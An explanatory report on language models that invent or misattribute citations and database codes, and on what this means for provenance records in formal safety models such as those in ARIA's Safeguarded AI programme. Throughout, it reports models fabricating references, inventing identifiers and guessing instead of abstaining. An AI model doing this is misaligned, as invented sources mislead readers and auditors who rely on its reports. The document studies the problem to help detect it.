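# Fabricated and unverifiable citations from language models, and what they mean for provenance records

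## What a provenance record claims and how a citation can fail

People use language models to write scientific papers, court filings, software and mathematical models of real systems. Some of the references in this text name works that were never published, and others name real works that do not contain what the text credits to them. In a mathematical model, these errors matter most for the numbers, many of which have to come from other people's measurements. A later reader may have only the reference to go on. A provenance record is the stored account of which source, step, and person or program each part of a mathematical model came from.

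Suppose an AI system builds a model of a gas plant, and the model includes the assumption that an emergency shutdown valve fails in any given year with probability 0.02. Next to the number is a provenance field, the entry in the record that names the source of one assumption. It might point to *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, a handbook of failure rates that Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021) compiled at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. (The handbook is real and covers such valves. The 0.02 is made up.)

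That field amounts to four claims. The first is that the handbook exists. The second is that the title, authors, year and any identifier in the reference all lead to it. The third is that the handbook supports the value, either by stating 0.02 or by giving something from which 0.02 follows. The fourth is that the AI system took the value from the handbook.

A checker can test a citation in two obvious ways. In an existence check, the checker looks up the source to see whether the handbook exists and, by comparing every detail, whether it is the one named. In a support check, the checker reads the source to see whether it backs the claim. Neither check shows the value's origin, which here means whatever actually led the model to write the number.

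### How each assertion can fail

| Kind of citation | What goes wrong | Example for the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The source does not exist | The field names a 2018 valve survey that nobody carried out |
| Misattributed | The source exists but does not support the value | The field names a real handbook, which gives a different figure for that valve |
| Unverifiable | A checker can neither confirm nor refute the citation | The field reads "manufacturer's test data" |
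| Post-rationalised | The source supports the value, but the value did not come from it | The AI system produced 0.02 first and found an agreeing handbook afterwards |

Some references don't fit neatly into any of these rows because their parts point to different works. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models to fill in missing references in biomedical passages. One answer gave the exact title of a real study of cardiovascular fat tissue, but its identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, belonged to an article on orthodontics. A reader who searches for the title would find the right study, but software reading a provenance field would probably follow the identifier and retrieve the orthodontics article.

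Whether such a reference counts as fabricated depends on the definition. Topaz and colleagues classify it separately as a "partial match" and reserve "fabricated" for titles that match no paper. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify references, uses a stricter rule, under which a citation is hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all of its essential details. The orthodontics case would probably count as a hallucination under that rule. Comparing published fabrication rates therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

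Fabricated references are hard to spot by eye because their parts are often plausible. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports that manual inspection found respectable venues paired with titles that appear in no index, surnames from the right field recombined into author lists that match no paper, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones. Topaz and colleagues often found real papers cited with the correct first author but invented coauthors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a study in which Ansari hand-coded 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and found that every one combined a main defect with secondary ones. A provenance form that requires an author, a year and a well-formed identifier would accept most of these citations.

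Whether a citation is classed as fabricated or unverifiable depends on how thoroughly someone searched for it. Topaz and colleagues searched four indexes (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar), and they acknowledge that their "fabricated" class could include a real work that the indexes lack or whose title a model had heavily reworded. Those indexes are meant to cover biomedical articles, but often not engineering data. *Chapter 6. Reliability Data Sources*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists sources of failure rates, including manufacturers' internal statistics, expert judgement and the maintenance system of a single plant, which outsiders can read only with the owner's approval. So a provenance field may be filled in honestly and still be unverifiable for most readers.

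None of these failures makes the value false. The valve may well fail about once in fifty years, whatever source the AI system cited for that figure. For question answering, *Citation Failure* (2025) distinguishes response failure, where the answer is wrong, from citation failure, where the answer is valid but the cited evidence doesn't adequately support it. A wrong answer can also carry a correct citation, because the cited document may be mistaken, as Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

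A fabricated source removes the reason for believing the value. Before the check, the reader thought that field data supported 0.02. Afterwards, the reader has only a number that a program wrote, which could be a decent guess. The sensible response is to look for a real source and see whether it supports the number. The bad citation is also some evidence that the value is wrong. In experiments with 18 language models, *Citation Failure* found that citations were consistently better where the answers were correct. Bad citations and wrong values can occur separately, but they tend to occur together, and a reader who finds one invented source in a record has some grounds for suspecting the entries around it.

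### Origin, parametric memory and retrieval

A language model can draw an answer from two places, so a citation can be accurate and still misstate where a claim came from. The first is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts; what the model absorbs this way is its parametric memory. The second is text that somebody supplies while the model is answering. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the combination its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. For each question, a retriever picked the few chunks that matched best, and a language model wrote an answer with the question and those chunks as input. Part of the motive was provenance, which the paper lists as an open problem for models that have only their parameters. With retrieval, a reader can at least inspect the retrieved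 text.

A system can retrieve a document without using it, and the 2020 paper contains evidence of this. On one set of questions, the system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. In another test, the system wrote the titles of two Hemingway novels. A retrieved document strongly influenced the first word or so of each title but had much less influence on the rest, and Lewis and colleagues concluded that the model's parameters were enough to complete the titles. They then gave the opening words "The Sun" to a version of the model with no retrieval, and it completed *The Sun Also Rises*.

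Wallat and colleagues turn this into a definition. Take a statement *s* and a cited document *a*. The citation is faithful if three conditions hold:

- *a* is among the documents that the model retrieved;
- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* had a causal effect on the model's producing *s*.

A post-rationalised citation fails the causal condition. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin", and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have had "Berlin" in its parameters and attached the document because the two agreed. The output is the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from it which happened. Wallat and colleagues conjecture that an evaluator needs to know the process as well as the citation.

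For a fact like the capital of Germany, it hardly matters whether a system found its source before or after producing the statement. Once somebody has confirmed that the document supports the statement, there is good reason to believe it. The order matters more for failure rates because sources disagree. A generic handbook, a manufacturer and a plant operator may each give a different figure for the same valve. A system that starts from 0.02 and searches for agreement will tend to find the source that agrees and pass over the others, so the reader sees a match that looks like independent confirmation. The matching can also be crude. In the Berlin example, a model that looks for the word "Berlin" might instead cite the second document, which mentions only the city's night-life. Similarly, a model might support the valve's figure by citing any table that happens to contain 0.02, which would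 be a misattributed citation.

### Formal world models and the audits they need

A provenance field matters most when someone wants to prove something from the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches to AI safety with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world around it, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, in the best case a formal proof, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For the gas plant, the world model would contain the valve and its 0.02, the specification might cap the yearly probability of a large gas release, and the verifier would show that the AI controller keeps the plant under the cap. Because the certificate is relative to the world model,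 the verifier takes the 0.02 as given.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

- Level 0: no world model; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to specific human-made models, for instance ones from the scientific literature.
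- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human domain experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification covers every possible world.

The paper suggests that language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program, meaning code that describes a random process. The program could reach Level 2, Level 3 or possibly Level 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it, so further auditing can raise its level without any change to the code.

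Both the Level 2 test and the Level 3 audit depend on sources. Whoever runs the Level 2 test needs real published models to compare against, and if an AI system picks them, a misattributed citation makes the comparison unreliable. At Level 3, an expert can judge the model's structure by reasoning about whether the valve is upstream of the tank or whether the equations conserve mass. But reasoning can't establish the valve's failure rate, so the expert has to ask where that number came from. Level 4 depends on sources too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a perfect model of physics would still leave open whether a given molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that only data and observation can supply.

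Safety engineers have long had a document for this purpose, which Lundteigen and Rausand call a data dossier. It presents and justifies the choice of data for each element of a reliability model. The SINTEF handbook devotes its longest chapter to such dossiers, and Ottermo and colleagues aimed for data that are "credible, traceable, documented and justified", in line with two international standards for safety systems. The handbook also covers less obvious assumptions, such as the independence of failures. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' illustrations, two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/*n*, so the combined rate is at most 1/*n*² if the failures are independent. That assumption needs a source as much as the rates do, and the handbook has a table of "common cause factors" that describe how often redundant components fail together.

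Engineers adapt published values, so a support check takes more than searching a handbook for the number. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example in which known equipment moves to the seabed, 400 metres down. They start from a base rate of 2.6 failures per million hours, or roughly a 2.3% chance of failure in a year. They weight six factors, such as environment and frequency of use, multiply each weight by a score for how much harsher the new site is, and report 10.2 failures per million hours, or about 8.5% a year. No handbook contains that figure, so a checker has to redo the calculation. Doing so reveals an error, because the weights and scores on the slide give 7.9 per million hours. A checker could not find this error from a provenance field that named only the source of the base rate.

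One reply, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that a world model should represent its own uncertainty. They give a simple bound. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that satisfies the specification in the model for *n* steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points seem right. But somebody has to choose ε, and a modeller who believes that a number comes from a published handbook will choose a small one. A fabricated citation can therefore lead the modeller to set ε too low, because it makes a guess look like a measurement.

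### Trust and provenance in the Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs a programme on this line of work, initially led by Dalrymple. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis (May 2026), Ammann expects AI agents to produce more formal models and proofs than people can review line by line. As that happens, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and audit carefully. Ammann calls for tools that help people examine assumptions "where assurance claims ground out", for example by revealing hidden assumptions and counterexamples. The tools should also let people inspect the provenance of specific choices and changes.

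The planned database would keep branches and dead ends as provenance, and would guarantee that any stored theorem is true, given the proof checker and its axioms. The provenance would mainly record what happened inside the system. It would show which agent put 0.02 into the model and when, but not whether a handbook supports that value. For scientific models in fields such as climate and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, but a model with an invented source can be entirely consistent.

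ARIA has also changed who will write these models. It moved £18m from machine-learning work to tooling because general AI systems had improved faster than it expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that many of the abilities a specialist team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive by default, and that the toolkit's scope would widen to include "more informal knowledge". The programme is counting on general-purpose models, so its references will be subject to whatever faults those models' references have.

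### The PROV vocabulary

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), a specification from the web standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), defines a standard vocabulary for provenance records with three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as the handbook or the value 0.02. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as the run in which the AI system wrote the model. An agent bears responsibility, such as the engineer or the software. PROV also distinguishes using a thing from deriving something from it. For example, a painting does not derive from a paint that the painter mixed but never put on the canvas.

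PROV records these assertions without testing them. The standard doesn't specify how to establish a derivation, and its entities "may be real or imaginary", so a record can include a handbook that nobody wrote. PROV has a validity check, but *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) defines a valid record as a consistent history, in which, for instance, no activity uses a thing before it exists. *The PROV Data Model*, in the documentation for the Python library prov, explains that PROV captures someone's account of what happened and that two conflicting accounts can both be valid. However, a record can include its own provenance, so that a reader who doubts the 0.02 can find out who entered the source and when.

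## Tests that ask models for references and identifiers

A language model that cannot look anything up writes a reference like everything else, one short piece of text at a time. At each step it computes how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, and picks a likely one. Suppose an engineer asks such a model for a source for a shutdown valve's failure rate. The model easily reproduces the format, because its training text contained many references with the same layout. The first surname will probably be common in reliability papers. The title will combine words like "shutdown valve" and "failure data", and the journal will be a real one in the right field. Each piece fits the pieces before it, but the model never checks that the whole reference exists.

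A language model usually gives the right reference for a famous paper, because its training text repeats the title and authors so often that the correct continuation is far more likely than any other. For a valve survey that only three other papers cite, the true title may be no more likely than a dozen invented ones. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes fabricated references as combinations of author names, venues and technical words that each occur often in a field.

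The model could still decline to answer, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and grading both discourage this. Training on next-word prediction can favour a plausible completion over an admission of doubt. Grading discourages abstaining when a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero. If the test deducted *c* points for a wrong answer, a guess would earn *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a one-point penalty, a model should guess only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

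References that recur when someone repeats a question are more likely to be real, as we would expect if real references come from memory and fabricated ones come from chance combinations. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models. Titles given by only one model matched a real publication 16.5% of the time, while titles given by two models matched 87.4% of the time. When a single model received the same prompt three times, 28.6% of the references that appeared once matched a real publication, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

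Newer references are also more likely to be invalid, as one would expect if models' memory depends on repetition. Xu and colleagues found that 27.6% of the references that models dated to 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated to 2025. Part of that increase must be because the training data ended before most 2025 papers appeared.

### Fabrication rates

In an early study that Naser summarises, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

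Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, examined what affects the fabrication rate. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write six reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 citations. For each of three psychiatric disorders, it wrote a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments. The disorders ranged from major depressive disorder, which has a huge literature, to body dysmorphic disorder, which is less well known. Of the 176 citations, 19.9% were fabricated. The news site Tech.co reports that 45.4% of the 141 real ones contained errors. By these figures, about 56% of all the citations were fabricated or contained errors, although Linardon and colleagues describe the total as nearly two-thirds.

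Familiarity had a clear effect, with Naser giving fabrication rates of 6% for major depressive disorder and 28% to 29% for the less visible disorders. The effect of specificity was less consistent. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o fabricated more references in the specialised review than in the general one (16.7%), but for body dysmorphic disorder, citation accuracy was particularly low in the general review. Each review had only about 30 citations, so I would not rely on differences between single reviews.

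In GhostCite, a much larger study, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked 331,809 of them against bibliographic databases and the web. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was between 21% and 24% for GLM-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max, between 40% and 50% for Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick, 51% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and above 70% for ERNIE 4.5, ByteDance's UI-TARS, Grok 4 Fast and Phi-4.

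Differences between models explain part of that range, but the same model can also score very differently in different tests. GhostCite and Naser's study both test DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and Naser reports results under a strict and a looser matching rule.

| Model | Xu and colleagues | Naser, strict rule | Naser, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
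| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | not tested | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not tested | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The share of references counted as hallucinated depends heavily on the matching rule. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 by how closely its title, authors and year matched a database entry. The strict rule required a score of 80, and the looser rule required 65. Across all ten models, 41.7% of references were unmatched under the strict rule and about 17.4% under the looser one. The looser rule is probably the better guide to whether a source exists, because when Naser had a model with web search look up 75 references that scored between the two thresholds, it classified 71 as real. Many of the "hallucinations" under the strict rule are therefore real papers cited with garbled details. Those errors are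 still defects in a provenance record, but a person can usually correct them.

Studies also differ in how they treat doubtful cases. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* sorted 17,443 references into existing, fabricated and unresolved. With the plainest prompt, 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references existed, 15.7% were fabricated and 46.2% were unresolved. Its fabrication rate could therefore be anywhere from about 16% to 62%, depending on how many of the unresolved references were fabricated. When people checked 35 unresolved references from across the study, they found 16 fabrications and 4 real works, and could not settle the other 15.

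The rate of fabricated references depends on the subject as much as on the scoring. In GhostCite, the average rate ran from 28.8% for language processing to 80.2% for digital libraries, and DeepSeek V3.1 alone ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a miscellaneous category. Naser found 26.6% for language processing and AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science and 50.1% for structural engineering. The structural engineering figure is the most relevant to the gas plant. Engineers publish much of their work in subscription journals, which Naser thinks are less represented in training data, and valve reliability is a narrower subject than any of these.

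Xu and colleagues told each model to give "realistic and credible references", exactly 10, 20 or 30 of them, and never to return an empty list. These instructions did not allow a model to give fewer, even if it had only six real papers to offer. The researchers call their rates a controlled baseline and warn against treating them as estimates for ordinary use. Their headline figures also pool runs with web search switched on and off. Search made little difference on average, but GPT-5's rate went from 42.5% without it to 59.0% with it. They controlled search through a third-party service, so these results may not apply to the search products that the developers themselves offer.

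Model rankings are not very consistent across tests. *Assessing the Performance of 8 AI Chatbots in Bibliographic Reference Retrieval* (Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista, 2026) checked 400 references and found that Grok and DeepSeek did better than ChatGPT, but in GhostCite Grok was among the worst. Newer models are not always better. Under Naser's strict rule, OpenAI's small model improved from 45.3% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.4% (GPT-5-mini), while Anthropic's got worse, from 48.8% (Claude Haiku 3.5) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5).

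All of these rates describe what models write on request, before any author has chosen or checked a reference. In *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations*, Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin (2026) generated 74,196 references with nine models to study how fabrication happens. They also examined 127,063 references in papers published in 2023 and confirmed only eight fabrications. Those papers predate most of the growth in AI-assisted writing, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, report a sharp rise in fabrications since then.

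### Stricter demands for citations

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) used Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot to generate 36 academic-style documents. Some prompts imposed citation requirements of varying strictness, and others imposed none. An automated checker then compared each reference with the records in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv.

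Stricter citation requirements were associated with higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references. Without constraints, the documents more often contained unsupported conceptual claims. In both cases the system had no source for what it wrote, so requiring citations only moved the problem from the claims to the references, where it is harder to see.

The study is small, averaging nine documents per system. Its "invalid or inconsistent" class includes fabrications, real papers cited wrongly, and probably some real works that the three indexes lack. Davis and Mahmoud conclude that hallucination depends on the structure of the task and not just on the difficulty of the topic. The structure clearly matters, but the results from Linardon, Naser and Xu suggest that the topic also matters a great deal.

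Larger experiments support the main finding. Naser put the same questions to the ten models without asking for references, and a conservative parser found no formal citation in any of the 3,030 answers. At least in that test, the models fabricated references only when asked for references. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* tested several kinds of request on 144 research questions. When the prompt required sources from a set range of years, usually about the last five, the share of references that checkers could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Almost every reference had a year inside the range, so a form that checked only the year would have accepted nearly all of them.

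A stricter prompt does not always lower the share of confirmed references. In the same study, Claude Sonnet's confirmed share rose to 47.5% when the prompt required a survey-style text with eight references instead of five, perhaps because a broad survey can draw on well-known papers. The two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, did worse under that prompt. The date range both added a rule and steered the models towards recent papers, which they reproduce badly anyway. The harm seems to come from demanding references that the model does not have, so a longer list is harmless if the model has enough real papers to fill it.

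A mandatory provenance field requires an AI system to give a reference for every assumption, even when it has no source. Suppose a gas plant model contains 200 assumptions, and the system has a real source for 120 of them. If the form accepts blanks, a reader can see which 80 assumptions lack support and start looking for data. If it rejects blanks, the record looks complete, but the reader has to check all 200 references to find the 80 bad ones.

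Removing the source field would be a mistake, because the unconstrained documents in Davis and Mahmoud's test had unsupported claims instead. A better form would accept "no source found" as a full answer, and the people who score the record would have to accept it too. A completeness score that counts filled fields encourages guessing, as does an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Extra conditions, such as requiring every source to be less than five years old, are likely to make the problem worse unless the system can search for such sources.

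Asking a model to check its own references is a poor substitute for looking them up. Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked it to judge whether each was valid. Average accuracy was 38%, even with search switched on, while random guessing would give 50%. The test was hard, because the invalid references came from published papers and included real works with wrong details.

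### Codes and database identifiers

Models also invent database identifiers. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and biology, where an ontology gives each concept its own code. In the Gene Ontology, for example, "kidney development" is GO:0001822 and "kidney morphogenesis" is GO:0060993. A model can sometimes reconstruct a paper's title from a rough idea of the paper, but it can't work out a code this way because the numbers have no connection to the words.

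In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the codes of 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, which covers signs and symptoms of disease, and 4,023 Gene Ontology terms for parts of cells. They told the models to return only the code. GPT-4o gave the correct code for 8.8% of the symptom terms and 17.8% of the cell terms, and Llama did so for 9.3% and 16.7%. About 40% of the symptom terms had never been used to annotate a disease, and the success rate for those terms was 0.3%.

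These accuracy figures combine two kinds of error: codes that do not exist and real codes that belong to something else. Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues separated the two in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) for an older set of models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pythia 12B. On the Gene Ontology, GPT-4 was right 12.7% of the time, and only 7.6% of its errors were invented codes. Out of 100 answers, roughly 13 were correct, 7 were invented codes and 80 were real codes for the wrong concept. On ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, invented codes made up 30% of GPT-4's errors.

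Many of GPT-4's wrong answers were real codes that belonged to other terms. The Gene Ontology had 42,854 concepts and its codes have seven digits, so a random number would match a real code less than once in 200 tries. GPT-4 was evidently reproducing codes from its training text and attaching them to the wrong terms. Someone who checked only that each code existed would have accepted more than nine in ten of its Gene Ontology answers, although about seven in eight were wrong.

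In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for clinical records, using 272 hospital discharge summaries. In one setup, the researchers marked the phrases and the model had to supply a code for each. The first three columns of figures below divide up all the answers, and the last two count each distinct code once, however often the model used it.

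| Model | Code does not exist | Real code, differs from reference answer | Matches reference answer | Malformed (distinct codes) | Retired (distinct codes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 55.9% | 29.8% | 36.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 34.1% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 41.9% | 38.8% | 51.5% | 4.0% |

The first column is the most reliable, because anyone can look up whether a code is in the vocabulary. The second column probably overstates the errors. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells medical coding software, and many of the reference answers came from its own product. A code can also differ from the reference answer by being slightly broader or narrower, as "adverse reaction" is broader than "adverse reaction to drug". Even allowing generously for such cases, real codes used in the wrong place were likely at least as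 common as invented ones.

Almost all the nonexistent codes broke the vocabulary's formatting rules. A SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit calculated from the digits before it, and in most arrangements more than 99% of the malformed codes had the wrong check digit. A short program could reject these without consulting a database, but it would miss retired codes, which are well formed and used to be correct. DOIs, the usual identifiers for papers, have no check digit, so the only way to check one is to look it up.

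Some of GPT-5.2's answers came from another vocabulary. For MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, it sometimes gave 787-2, the correct code in LOINC, a system for laboratory tests, and at other times 33728-7, the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour. A provenance field therefore has to name the database as well as the code, and a checker has to look up what the code refers to, as with the PubMed identifier that belonged to an orthodontics article.

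The pressure to fill every field seems to matter here too, though less clearly. When the models had to code every phrase, the share of distinct codes that did not exist was 38% for GPT-5.2, 34% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a second arrangement, where the models chose which phrases to code, the shares were 28%, 25% and 35%. But the two Claude models did worst in a third arrangement, where they chose the phrases and also had to count their exact positions in the text, so freedom to choose evidently does not explain all of the differences.

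Born and colleagues found almost no relation between how often a concept appears in discharge summaries and how often a model invented its code. The phrases that most often led to invented codes were everyday abbreviations from blood tests. I think this is compatible with Hier and colleagues' finding that familiarity was the best predictor of success, though the two results seem to conflict. Doctors write "MCV" constantly but rarely write its code beside it, and Hier and colleagues found that exposure to the codes themselves is what helps. A model may therefore have hardly ever seen the identifier of a well-known valve.

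When the models instead chose from five candidates retrieved by a search, they gave almost no nonexistent codes, but at most about a fifth of their codes matched the reference answers.

### How often current models guess

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than the ones in these tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on factual questions with its AA-Omniscience test. The measure is the share of questions on which a model gave an answer instead of declining, among those it failed to answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

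These figures measure the habit of guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe, not how often models fabricate citations or how often they are wrong overall. A model that answered 90% of the questions correctly and guessed on 59% of the rest would be wrong on about 6% of all questions. The gap between 4% and 59% suggests that developers have some control over this habit. A model that declines as readily as Gemini 4 Argon might well leave a provenance field blank where another model would invent a source, if the form allows a blank.

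## Audits of reference lists in scientific papers

An invented reference does little harm if the author deletes it before publishing. Counting the ones that survive requires checking the reference lists of finished papers. Two groups published very large audits of such lists in May 2026. Both found that fabricated references have become much more common since 2024, but the rates they reported for biomedical papers differ about twentyfold.

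### An estimate from unmatched titles

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three of these hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds the full text of biomedical journal articles, and they took a 10% random sample of its recent papers. The arXiv papers run from January 2020 to August 2025, so they cover almost three years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

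The procedure looks only at titles:

1. A program extracts the title from each reference and searches for it in a local index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic work. This step matched 95.1% of references.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the unmatched references and removes those that are probably not academic works. That cut the unmatched share to 2.33%.
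3. The program searches again with cleaned-up titles, because it had misread some of them the first time. The unmatched share fell to 1.54%.
4. The researchers look up the rest in Google Scholar, which covers more than the other two databases.

The remaining references are "unmatched", but not necessarily fabricated. Zhao and colleagues inspected such references by hand and found formatting errors and real works that the main databases lack. These problems are much older than language models, and the unmatched share stayed fairly flat until late 2022, then climbed. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as the normal error rate and count only the excess as fabricated.

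If 100 of every 10,000 references in PubMed Central were unmatched in 2022 and 127 were unmatched in August 2025, the method would attribute 27 of the 127 to language models without showing which 27. (The 100 is hypothetical, but the excess of 27 is the real estimate.) Each of the 127 would have about a 21% chance of being fabricated, so accusing an author on this evidence alone would be wrong about four times in five. Epidemiologists estimate deaths from a heat wave similarly, by comparing total deaths with those in an ordinary summer, without having to determine the cause of any single death.

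These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Collection | Share of references | Per 10,000 references | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 21 | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 191 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 27 | 8,140 |

If the trend held until December, the four collections took in about 150,000 fabricated references in 2025. The unrounded figure is 146,932, which implies more precision than the estimate has.

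The estimate depends on the normal error rate staying constant. If authors started to cite more software, blog posts or very new preprints after 2022, some of those references would get past the cleaning step and add to the excess. Zhao and colleagues do have evidence that language models are involved. Across arXiv subfields, the rate of fabricated references rises with the estimated use of language models in writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same relationship holds between individual papers. They also think their figures are very likely too low, because the matching allows small errors and checks only the title, so a reference with a real title and invented authors passes.

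### A count of references with PubMed identifiers

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet, instead judged references one by one. This audit is separate from Topaz's test of 26 language models. They started with 125.6 million references in 2.47 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. They kept the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, retrieved the record for each identifier, and compared it with the reference printed in the citing paper.

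Where the two differed, a program removed parsing errors and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed references that were probably just sloppy, such as those with shortened titles. The researchers searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They recorded a reference error if a title turned up under a different identifier, and a fabrication if it didn't turn up at all.

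The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 from 2023 contained at least one. For papers from 2025 the share was one in 458, and for those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts. They estimated its precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be real works. The check did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system finds.

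CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports a higher rate of fabricated references in review articles than in other papers, at 16.7 versus 10.6 per 10,000 papers. This matters to anyone who builds models, because a review is a natural place to look for a parameter value.

### Why the two rates differ

Topaz and colleagues report fabricated references per paper, while Zhao and colleagues report them per reference. Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers, or about 39 per paper. In the last quarter of 2025 they found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Dividing by 39 gives about 1.3 per 10,000 references, compared with the 27 that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central from a few months earlier. Zhao and colleagues also estimate 8,140 fabricated references for a single month, about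 twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

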